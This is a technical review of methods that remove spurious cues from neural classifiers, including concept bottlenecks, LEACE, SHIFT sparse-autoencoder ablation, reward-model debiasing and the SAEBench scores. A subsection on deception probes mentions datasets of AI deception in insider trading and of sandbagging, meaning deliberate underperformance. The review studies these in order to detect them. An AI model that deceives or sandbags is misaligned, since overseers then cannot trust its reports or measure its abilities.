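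Anyone with those labels could refit the last layer instead. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with an unchanged ImageNet network of the same type and reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.7% for the autoencoder. Darbinyan and colleagues left out DFR's penalty on the weights, so the 82.9% in the table, which they call an upper bound, applies only to unpenalised fits. They acknowledge that other ways of fitting the linear layer can find better solutions.

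$N$, the number of coordinates or directions to keep, sets the strength of these edits and strongly affects accuracy. Keeping 100 coordinates of DINOv2 instead of 700 lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.6% to 79.8%. The paper plots test accuracy against $N$ but gives no rule for choosing $N$ without the test set, so its best figures may be somewhat optimistic, even though the researchers knew exactly which pixels made up the cue.

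### Concept scores that carry extra information

Deleting a concept's weight removes the cue only if no other concept's score contains information about it. Researchers use the term leakage for information in a score beyond the concept it is named for. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Mahinpei and colleagues and by Margeloiu and colleagues, that found leakage in bottlenecks trained end to end. Training can adjust the scores in such a model, so the difference between a "dog" score of 0.93 and one of 0.97 may come to encode something other than dogs.

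A bottleneck built on a frozen network can't adapt its scores in this way, but its concept directions may overlap. Suppose that the directions for "dog" and "legs" both have length one and a cosine of 0.5 between them, and that the class "table" gives each score a weight of 1. Moving the activations one unit along the dog direction then raises the score for "table" by

$$1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.5 = 1.5$$

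If someone deletes the weight on "dog", the same movement still produces an increase of 0.5. Rescaling the remaining weight from 1 to 2, as in the MetaShift experiment, brings the increase back to 1. With as many independent concept directions as there are activations, the scores determine the whole activation vector, and naming them does not impose any restriction.

One response is to project the dog direction out of the activations before computing any scores. In this example, this reduces the effect along that direction to zero, but other directions may still contain some information about the dog.

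The hybrid bottleneck has a more obvious leak, because its second classifier sees all the activations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes this as keeping accuracy but sacrificing faithfulness to the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the hybrid's smaller gain from deletion and rescaling, about six points compared with nine without the second classifier, to leftover cue information. But in their user study the two versions gained almost the same amount, so the size of the leak seems to depend on the concepts and scenarios. They suggest that future work limit the second classifier's influence. Removing that classifier would close the leak but lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points.

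*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites an information-theoretic measure by Makonnen and colleagues that could help detect leakage. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) changes how the bottleneck obtains its concepts. It extracts directions from the network's activations, has a multimodal language model name and score them, and then rebuilds each image's activations as a combination of a few concepts. Because overlapping concepts must divide the activations between them, each no longer counts the shared part in full. This should reduce the kind of leakage in the table example, but a concept's name still may not cover everything its direction represents.

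### Directions that contain the intended feature

An edit can also remove too much. This is probably why INLP lost accuracy on the tweets, since a cue direction estimated from examples where the cue and the intended feature are correlated tilts towards the intended feature. Ravfogel and colleagues also edited a simple word-count classifier of biographies and listed the words whose weights changed most. "Ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" came first, as expected, but some of the others had no evident connection with gender.

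Within-class erasure and Holstege and colleagues' SPLICE are two responses, and both need examples in which the cue and the label do not match. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* offers a third, which jointly estimates a direction for the cue and a direction for the task. It requires the two to be at right angles, on the assumption that networks represent distinct concepts separately. This can correct a tilt in the estimated directions as long as the cue labels and task labels differ. If they are identical, it is impossible to tell from the data which direction to remove.

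A direction taken from other data avoids the correlation in the training set. The Broden images of dogs, for example, don't depend on whether tables appear with dogs in MetaShift. Text directions have the same advantage, but they can bring in correlations from the image-text model's own training. Before any edit, CLIP's ViT-L recognised 94.8% of landbirds on land but 47.7% of those on water, though it had seen no Waterbirds training images. If its text vector for "waterbird" partly encodes water, its vector for "water" may well partly encode waterbirds.

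The damage from an erasure also depends on the method. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, at every layer of several language models, using labels from an automatic tagger. In the largest model they tested, LLaMA 30B, prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.16 with an earlier method that ignores correlations between activations. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. Both methods removed the same named concept, so much of the extra error under the earlier method was presumably damage to something else. If the researchers had used only that method, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. They call for further tests on much narrower concepts, to measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

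## Experiments on switching off sparse-autoencoder features

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) starts from the SAE features that most affect the classifier, whereas every edit in the previous section started from the name of a cue. A person then decides which of those features to switch off. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on their ambiguous biographies, without disambiguating labels.

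### Ranking the features

Nobody could read all the features. Pythia-70M, the smaller of the two language models in the experiment, has only 70 million parameters, but its 19 autoencoders have more than 600,000 features between them. Marks and colleagues therefore score each feature by its *indirect effect*, which is how much the classifier's loss changes when they set the feature to zero. Let $C(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and let $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$ be its loss. The indirect effect of a feature with strength $f$ is

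$$\mathrm{IE}(f) = m(x \mid f \leftarrow 0) - m(x)$$

A positive value means that the classifier does worse without the feature. The exact calculation would need a separate run of the network for every feature on every biography. A gradient gives an estimate for all the features at once:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(f) = -f\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}$$

But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas ablation reduces the feature's strength to zero. Suppose that $f = 4$ and the log-odds of the correct answer equal $f$. Ablation then raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.69, so the true effect is about 0.68. The gradient estimate is only 0.07, because at $f = 4$ the classifier is already so confident that small changes in $f$ barely affect the loss.

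The remedy is to average the gradient over ten strengths between zero and $f$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(f) = -f \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\right|_{kf/10}$$

In the example, this gives 0.77, which is much closer. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate in most of the network but too low in the earliest layers, where features tend to respond to particular words. They therefore used the averaged version.

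The method sums each feature's scores over all the words in a biography, averages these totals over the training set, and keeps the feature if the average exceeds a threshold. On ambiguous data, gender features and profession features both lower the loss, so both rank highly and the ranking can't separate them.

### The biographies experiment

The classifier averages the activations of one layer of the language model over a whole biography, then applies a linear layer. SHIFT edits it in four steps:

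1. Rank the SAE features by their indirect effect on the ambiguous training data.
2. Interpret each high-ranking feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set all the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, refit the linear layer on the same ambiguous data, using the edited network's activations.

On Pythia-70M, 67 features passed the threshold, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The 12 they kept included a feature that responds to nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse".

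The version published at the 2025 ICLR conference adds Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with more than two billion parameters. For this model, the researchers judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. They also found features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. Some of these had large effects, but the researchers could not interpret them and left them switched on.

The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender, which would be 50% for a classifier that used only profession.

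| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
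| SHIFT, then refit | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Linear layer fitted to balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After the refit, both classifiers are within three points of the ones fitted to balanced data, even in their worst group, although the method used no disambiguating labels.

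Ablation alone leaves Gemma's worst group at 50.0%, but gender is probably not the reason. Because the four groups are equally large, the two averages imply that the classifier is only slightly less accurate where gender and profession don't go together as in training (74.5%) than where they do (77.5%). More likely, removing 43 features made it favour one profession over the other. Ambiguous data are enough to correct that bias, which would explain why the refit helps so much.

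Refitting could also have made the classifier rely on gender again. In the Gaussian example, refitting after half the cue was removed restored the original classifier exactly. Here, the share of answers that match gender changed only from 54.0% to 52.0% on Pythia and from 51.5% to 52.4% on Gemma. Ablation had presumably removed so much of the gender signal that profession became easier to learn than gender.

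The researchers knew the cue in advance because they had chosen gender and built the skew themselves. SHIFT doesn't require the user to know the cue beforehand, but this experiment doesn't test it with a user who doesn't. Later studies examine how reliably people and language models judge which features are irrelevant. The threshold and these judgements determined the strength of the edit, since SHIFT set to zero every feature judged irrelevant. Marks and colleagues state that they never tuned SHIFT on the balanced set.

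The researchers did use the balanced set once, to choose the layer that the Gemma classifier reads. For Pythia, they had chosen the second-to-last layer by its accuracy on ambiguous data, but on Gemma many layers did equally well by that measure. So they picked the one whose unedited classifier did worst on balanced data, to leave the most room for improvement. This choice makes the improvement look larger than it would at a typical layer, though it doesn't tune the edit itself.

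### Comparisons with other methods

Concept bottleneck probing also avoids the need for disambiguating labels. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical images by Yan and colleagues (2023). A person describes the intended feature instead of the cue, here using ten keywords for nursing, such as "hospital" and "triage", and ten for academia, such as "tenure" and "dissertation". Each concept direction is the language model's activation on one keyword minus the average over all twenty. The classifier's only inputs are the twenty cosine similarities between a biography's activations and these directions, and it learns its weights from the ambiguous data.

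Since this method includes a fit to the ambiguous data, the fair comparison is with SHIFT after refitting. SHIFT is 21 points better in Pythia's worst group but only about six points better in Gemma's. The method does respectably, given that it uses a list of twenty words and requires no autoencoder or feature reading. It did have a small advantage, because Marks and colleagues chose how to normalise the vectors by seeing which option performed better, and they don't say on which data.

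For the skylines, the researchers used the balanced set to choose what to ablate. For the feature skyline, they ablated the same number of features as in SHIFT, taking those in the same ranked list that contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT matched this skyline on Pythia's average accuracy and beat it in the worst group, by 76.0% to 62.9%. SHIFT could exceed this intended upper bound because the skyline's features were chosen for gender accuracy, not worst-group accuracy. Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements identified the best, or nearly the best, features to remove.

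That conclusion seems too strong, because the two selections could hardly have differed much. Any two sets of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43, and any two sets of 43 out of 46 share at least 40. The random control doesn't resolve this either, because its features came from the autoencoders as a whole, and most of those have no noticeable effect on this classifier. Ablating 55 random features from the list of 67 would have better shown how much the human judgement added to the ranking.

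The neuron skyline gives better evidence that the autoencoder matters. Neurons are the individual coordinates of the network's activations. The researchers chose which ones to switch off with the same unfair access to balanced data, but worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5% on Pythia and fell to 5.6% on Gemma, below the unedited classifier's 18.2%. The neurons that contribute most to predicting gender also help to predict profession. The researchers had also planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Volunteers rated the interpretability of the top SAE features for this task at 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 36.0 for the top neurons.

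### Deleting the words instead

A later replication of the Pythia experiment traced most of the improvement to features for individual words. Ten of the 55 ablated features come from the embedding layer, where the network has looked up each word but not yet combined it with its neighbours.

| Edit to the Pythia classifier | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
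| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Ablate all 55 features, then refit | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Delete gendered words, fit a new classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Switching off the ten word-level features works nearly as well as switching off all 55, and better than switching off the 45 from deeper in the network. For the last row, which needs no autoencoder, the replicators deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the ambiguous biographies and fitted a new linear classifier, which matched SHIFT after refitting. With a different language model, the same deletion gave 92.7% even when the classifier's only input was an average of the model's word embeddings.

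This is compatible with the findings of De-Arteaga and colleagues, who could still predict gender 65–68% of the time after deleting such words. A classifier trained on ambiguous data will mostly use the stronger signal, and the remaining gender signal is weaker than the words that separate nurses from professors.

Word deletion has its own weaknesses. Its accuracy was only 86.5% with a classifier on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues used, and it isn't obvious how anyone would have known to use layer 1 without balanced data. Deletion also requires knowing the cue and having a list of the words that express it, while SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

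The replicators claim that this dataset is too easy to show whether SHIFT is a good method, because an autoencoder that found only word-level features would pass. They expect the criticism to also apply to Gemma-2-2B but did not test that. The Gemma experiment used no embedding features, so the shortcut there would have to take a slightly different form, such as word-level features in the first few layers.

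In their post, they ask that future tests compare SHIFT with simpler edits, such as deleting words, and use classifiers that depend on more abstract features. Their examples are reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, and probes for deception. They also ask for tests on safety-relevant pairs of concepts, such as doing what a person wants and doing what merely looks good to that person. Benchmark studies have since turned SHIFT into an automated score for comparing autoencoders.

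### Image classifiers

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried feature ablation on Waterbirds and CelebA. They reversed the usual CelebA task, so that the classifier has to recognise gender and hair colour is the cue. Nobody read the features to choose them. For a threshold $\tau$, they ablated every feature $j$ in a layer for which

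$$\text{average } f_j \text{ with the cue} \;>\; \text{average } f_j \text{ without the cue} + \tau$$

They calculated these averages on training images labelled for the cue. They set $\tau$ by grid search on validation data, separately for each of CLIP's twelve layers. In one version, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed version, they accepted a drop of up to 4% in the other groups if the worst group improved.

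| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Features ablated, best layer | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Features ablated, relaxed search, best layer | 86.7% | 36.6% |

The experiment breaks SHIFT's rule twice, because it uses cue labels to choose the features and group labels to choose the threshold. Even with these labels, the strict search gained only two to three points. All of the CelebA percentages are consistent with a test set of 180 images per group, in which case the strict search's gain would be six photographs. The figures are also the best from twelve layers and several autoencoders, so some of the gain may come from selection.

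The selection rule may explain the weak result on Waterbirds. In the training set, 85% of the birds in front of water are waterbirds, compared with under 2% of the birds in front of land. A feature that was active at strength 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird would therefore average 0.84 higher on water backgrounds than on land backgrounds, close to the difference of 1 for a perfect water feature. Any threshold low enough to select imperfect water features would probably also select features for the birds. The same problem tilts a concept direction towards the intended feature when the cue and the label are correlated.

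Joseph and colleagues had more success when they could vary the cue without changing anything else in the image. CLIP can be misled by writing in a picture, and may classify almost anything as a tiger if the word "tiger" appears on it. To find the responsible features, they compared ordinary photographs with copies to which they had added misleading words. They then ablated 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer, about 1%, again tuning the settings on validation data. On three sets of pictures containing misleading words, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 points.

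### Stereotypes in a larger language model

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found that the method used to rank features can determine whether ablating them reduces a bias or increases it. They gave Gemma-2-9B, a chat model, lists of names or professions and asked it to assign a race or gender to each one. For professions, they also asked about education level. Recognising that a name is more common in one group is a legitimate use of demographic knowledge, but assigning a race to "janitor" is a stereotype. They wanted to remove the stereotypes while keeping the model's ability to recognise which groups a name is common in.

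They measured bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers $P$ and a reference distribution $R$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

which is zero when the two match. The reference was an even split for race and gender, and official US employment statistics for education. They ranked features by indirect effect or by correlation with a demographic category, took the top 100 in each layer, and ablated them without anyone judging their relevance. A third option was to ablate only the features that appeared on both lists.

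| Features taken from | Ranking | Change in bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | Indirect effect | Gender bias down 6.1% | Up 0.8% |
| Race of names | Indirect effect | Race bias down 34.2% | Down 2.1% |
| Race tasks | On both lists | Race bias up by over 95% at worst | About the same |
| Education for professions | Indirect effect | Education bias up 75.5% | |
| Education for professions | Correlation | Education bias down 30.7% | |

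After the ablation that increased education bias, the model tended to answer "Bachelor's degree" whatever the profession, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". The model defaulted to a common answer because the ablation had removed information that distinguishes one profession's requirements from another's. That information was part of the intended feature, since education level, unlike race, has a legitimate connection with profession.

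The effect also varied by profession, which is not visible in the averages. Ablating the race features brought the answers for engineers and sheriffs closer to an even split but moved those for janitors and carpenters further from it.

The features with the largest indirect effects responded mostly to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, not to words about race or gender. This could also be a problem for SHIFT, because someone reading the features one by one might well keep one for formal writing without realising that it contributes to a stereotype. In the biographies, by contrast, the features for "she" and "husband" were easy to recognise as related to gender.

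Shan and Mueller chose the features without using correct answers about individual professions, so their selection is close to SHIFT's rule. But they needed the reference distributions to learn that indirect effects worked for race but did harm for education. Without a reference, a user would have had no reason to switch methods.

### Reward models

Reward models are one of the harder cases that the replicators suggested. Developers train chatbots to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, so a chatbot can pick up any cue the reward model relies on. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop six reward models from favouring Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text.

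The researchers knew from the start that the cue was Markdown formatting. A language model wrote 500 responses in Markdown, along with copies that had the same words but no formatting. For each SAE feature, the researchers calculated how much more active it was on the formatted version, then scored it by dividing the average difference by the variance of that difference, after rescaling both. This score favours features that respond to formatting strongly and consistently. They ablated the ten features with the highest scores.

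The test was RM-Bench, in which a reward model has to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. The correct response has better formatting than the incorrect one in the Easy split, the same formatting in the Normal split, and worse formatting in the Hard split. The table gives averages calculated from the six models' individual results.

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
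| Ten SAE features ablated | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Ablation raises accuracy on the Hard split, lowers it only slightly on the Normal split, and lowers it on the Easy split, as expected when a helpful shortcut is removed. If formatting had no influence, accuracy would be about the same in all three splits. The gap between Easy and Hard shrinks by about 30%, from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so most of the effect remains, although Sun and colleagues write that ablation eliminates format-based differences.

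They also claim that effective debiasing requires a sparse decomposition, because the simpler edit in the last row brought overall accuracy close to chance. But that edit is a poor example of the alternatives to sparse decomposition, since it subtracts the same vector from every response, with or without formatting. In a purely linear model, this would change all scores by the same amount and leave every preference unchanged. Projecting out the formatting direction, or applying LEACE, would have been a fairer comparison.

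Their ablation also differs from SHIFT in replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the error term. In the layers they edited, reconstruction alone changed the reward scores by 0.65 to 1.14. Some of the changes in accuracy may therefore come from the reconstruction rather than from ablating the ten features.

The same pipeline improved accuracy in two smaller tests. In one, it raised the Hard accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma from 39.1% to 44.8%. In the other, the researchers added polite phrases to the incorrect responses, which lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Ablation then raised it to 66.0%.

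Reusing the features on other models was riskier. Sun and colleagues took ten features chosen on one reward model and ablated them in another, called Tulu. Its Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, which alone would have made this look like the most successful edit. But its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The edited model did better when the correct response had the worse formatting, so the edit had overcorrected.

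SteerRM selects features without correctness labels, so it follows SHIFT's rule in the narrow sense. It does require a known cue and pairs of texts that differ only in that cue. Such pairs are easy to make for Markdown but would be harder to make for flattery, because flattering and blunt responses usually differ in content too.

*BiasReducer* (2026) takes a more supervised approach to reward models. It trains an SAE-like model on the differences between preferred and rejected responses, and assigns some coordinates in advance to named attributes such as length, flattery and confidence. For length, it uses rewrites that make a response longer or shorter to determine which direction of the coordinate means "longer". This removes the need to interpret features afterwards but requires listing the cues beforehand, as a concept edit does.

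Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this risk for reward models that use several correlated cues, each of which carries some information about quality. Flattery and expressed confidence are most likely to replace length if an edit suppresses it. The same could happen when a classifier is refitted after SHIFT, because training on ambiguous data would reinforce any remaining cue that predicts the label. The biographies had one dominant cue, so that experiment could hardly have revealed the problem.

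### Deception probes

The other suggestion was to improve a deception probe, a linear classifier that predicts from a language model's activations whether the model's response is deceptive. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, did something similar without an autoencoder. They trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They assumed the probe picks up superficial features of the role-play scenarios as well as deception.

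Yoo and Skapars used the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions in which those activations vary most, instead of SAE features. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should carry over to new settings. No component scored above 6. They kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and refitted the probe on those alone, still using only the role-play data. For their skyline, they used labelled examples from the test setting to choose the components.

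They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen by description | Skyline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

(On the other insider-trading dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to compare methods.)

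Using the descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the skyline in one case and 25% in the other. A probe fitted to the 81 rejected components did worse than one fitted to the 19 retained ones on all three datasets, so the ratings contain some information. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as poorly as the full activations. In SHIFT, too, a ranking by influence only produces candidates, which then have to be judged for relevance.

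The selection follows SHIFT's rule, since the language model saw no examples from the test datasets. The choice of layer follows it less closely. Yoo and Skapars read the activations at layer 15 because an earlier study had found that probes transferred best from there, and that finding depended on labelled data from several settings. They tested one language model with one training dataset.

The method keeps only the directions that seem relevant, whereas SHIFT removes those that seem irrelevant. The method is stricter because it also removes features that nobody can interpret, while SHIFT leaves them in the classifier's input. Yoo and Skapars adapted the idea of judging directions by their descriptions partly from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who ablate unwanted concepts during fine-tuning rather than in a finished model.

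## Benchmark studies of sparse-autoencoder feature removal

SHIFT needs a person to judge dozens of features for a single classifier, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into an automatic score. If an autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate features, ablating the gender features should make a biased classifier better at recognising professions. The test has four steps:

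1. Train a linear classifier on ambiguous data, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses.
2. Rank the SAE features by how much they contribute to the output of a linear classifier.
3. Set the top $N$ features to zero.
4. Measure the accuracy of the classifier from step 1 on balanced data, without refitting it.

The classifier reads the same activations that the autoencoder rewrites, so no gradient estimate is needed for the ranking. If $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the feature's contribution is

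$$(v_i \cdot w)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\text{ with}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the feature's mean strength on texts with and without the concept that the classifier predicts. Features that are equally active on both kinds of text get a contribution of zero.

The *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) score is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation restores:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

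Here $A_{\text{baseline}}$ is the accuracy of the unedited classifier and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ that of a classifier trained on the intended feature with balanced data. In the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, accuracy was 61.9% before ablation, 88.5% after it, and 93.0% for the classifier fitted to balanced data. These accuracies would give a score of $26.6/31.1$, or about 0.86. On Gemma-2-2B the score would be $8.3/27.3$, or 0.30, although refitting the edited classifier on ambiguous data raised its accuracy to that of the balanced one. Because the score is calculated without refitting, it can be low even when the ablation has removed most of the cue.

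### Choosing features with labels of the cue

Karvonen and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the features in step 2. The first, like SHIFT, ranks them by their contribution to the biased classifier, but it uses a language model instead of a human judge. The second is quicker and needs no judge. It ranks the features by their contribution to a separate probe trained to predict the cue.

The quick version changes the test by choosing features with disambiguating examples that are labeled for the cue. A gender probe fitted to the ambiguous training set would be the biased classifier again, so the probe has to be fitted to biographies in which gender and profession vary independently. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this way of choosing features corresponds to the feature skyline in the original experiment. The resulting score measures how separable a known cue is, not whether anyone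 could have found that cue unaided.

They justify the shortcut partly by a correlation of 0.81 between autoencoders' scores with and without the language model's filter. This reasonably supports using the quick version to rank autoencoders, but it is weaker evidence that the two versions would remove a cue equally well, because their scores can be highly correlated even if every score is lower in one of them.

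The researchers also used balanced data to set up the biased classifiers. On Gemma-2-2B, training with large batches produced a classifier that nearly ignored gender, which left nothing to remove. Smaller batches produced classifiers that used both gender and profession, and the researchers kept only pairs of classes for which the classifier's answers matched each signal at least 60% of the time. The Gemma classifiers still relied mainly on profession, so the researchers reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve gender classification. For professors and nurses, the best autoencoder raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%. This is a legitimate test of whether the two signals can be separated, but the edit itself would not be useful in practice.

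### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels per text. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) extends the idea to any dataset that sorts texts into several classes, such as professions. For each class, the researchers train a probe that separates it from the others, ablate the $N$ features that contribute most to that probe, and measure the damage to all the probes. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of the features for class $i$. The score is the average damage to the targeted probe minus the average damage to the others:

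$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

(The published formula reverses the subtractions inside the brackets, which would make good scores negative.) Suppose ablating the features for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and that of each other probe by two percentage points. Dentists would then contribute $0.25 - 0.02 = 0.23$ to the average. No classifier in this test relies on a spurious cue, so TPP resembles SHIFT less than SCR does.

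In an early sign of trouble, an autoencoder with random weights did relatively well on TPP without the language model's filter. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the autoencoder having roughly 9,000 features active at once, far more than the 2,304 dimensions of the activations it was meant to simplify.

### Results from more than 200 autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included both scores in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures, and applied the suite to over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They trained the autoencoders, which had about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of Gemma-2-2B. For SCR they used four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the cue. They used the quick version throughout.

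On Gemma, the Matryoshka autoencoder separated features best by both scores, although several other designs reproduced the activations more accurately. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from each of several nested subsets of its features, so the smallest subset has to capture general concepts. The original design, which uses a simple penalty on total feature strength, did worst. Karvonen and colleagues reported a Matryoshka advantage of 30–40% on measures such as SCR. The advantage held in the usual range of about 40 to 200 features active at a time, but often disappeared above it.

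The advantage likely arises because training for sparsity favors designs that avoid activating general and specific features together. If a text activates a feature for "actress", the autoencoder can use fewer active features by leaving its "woman" feature inactive. Ablating the "woman" feature would then leave gender information intact in biographies of actresses. Larger autoencoders have more room for such specific features, and most designs got worse on SCR as they grew. The paper's text identifies Matryoshka as the only design that improved with size, but a chart caption also includes the original design.

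The advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test. They may be right, but the evidence for the ranking then comes mainly from one layer of one language model.

The number of ablated features matters a great deal. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times each on two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models. The averages were:

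| Features ablated | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 16,000 features | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| SCR, 65,000 features | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TPP, 16,000 features | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| TPP, 65,000 features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The smaller autoencoder's SCR score peaks at 50 ablated features and then falls, presumably because the additional ablations damage the intended feature. Even at the peak, ablation restores only about 40% of the lost accuracy, and finding the peak requires balanced data. The best score for an autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.24. These scores are far below the 0.86 from the original experiment, which used a small language model, a single pair of professions and autoencoders at many points in the network.

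The choice of $N$ also affects comparisons. The smaller autoencoder performs much better at ten features, but the two perform about equally well at 100. Karvonen and colleagues report their main results at 20, which they consider a practical number to inspect by hand. They found that the ranking of the designs was consistent between 5 and 50 but not at 500.

### The 2026 audit

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, had used SCR and TPP in *Feature Hedging* (2025). His audit applied three checks to six of SAEBench's measures.

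He first measured reseed noise, the variation in a score when the same autoencoder is tested again with a different random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation over five runs, the scores of two autoencoders, each tested once, have to differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For SCR with ten features on the larger Gemma Scope autoencoder, $s$ was 0.008 and the threshold was 0.031. For TPP with ten features, $s$ was 0.010, so the threshold is about 0.039, which is larger than the TPP score.

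This problem is serious for TPP at small $N$ but less so for SCR. The two autoencoders in the table differ by 0.11 on SCR with ten features, several times the threshold, so reseed noise can't explain that gap. It could easily explain the small differences that researchers often use to choose between variants of one design.

The second check used artificial data for which the right answer is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations by adding up a few of 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Some features are common and others rare, and some can be active only when a more general feature is. After training an autoencoder on these activations, one can match its learned directions to the true ones and take the average cosine as a measure of quality. Chanin did this for 35 autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, and calculated rank correlations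 between the benchmark scores and their true quality:

| Features ablated | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, concepts common enough for the autoencoder to learn | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, concepts probably too rare for it to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

The last row is a control that was meant to show no correlation, but it shows a stronger correlation than the row above it. TPP therefore does not measure how well the autoencoder has captured these concepts here.

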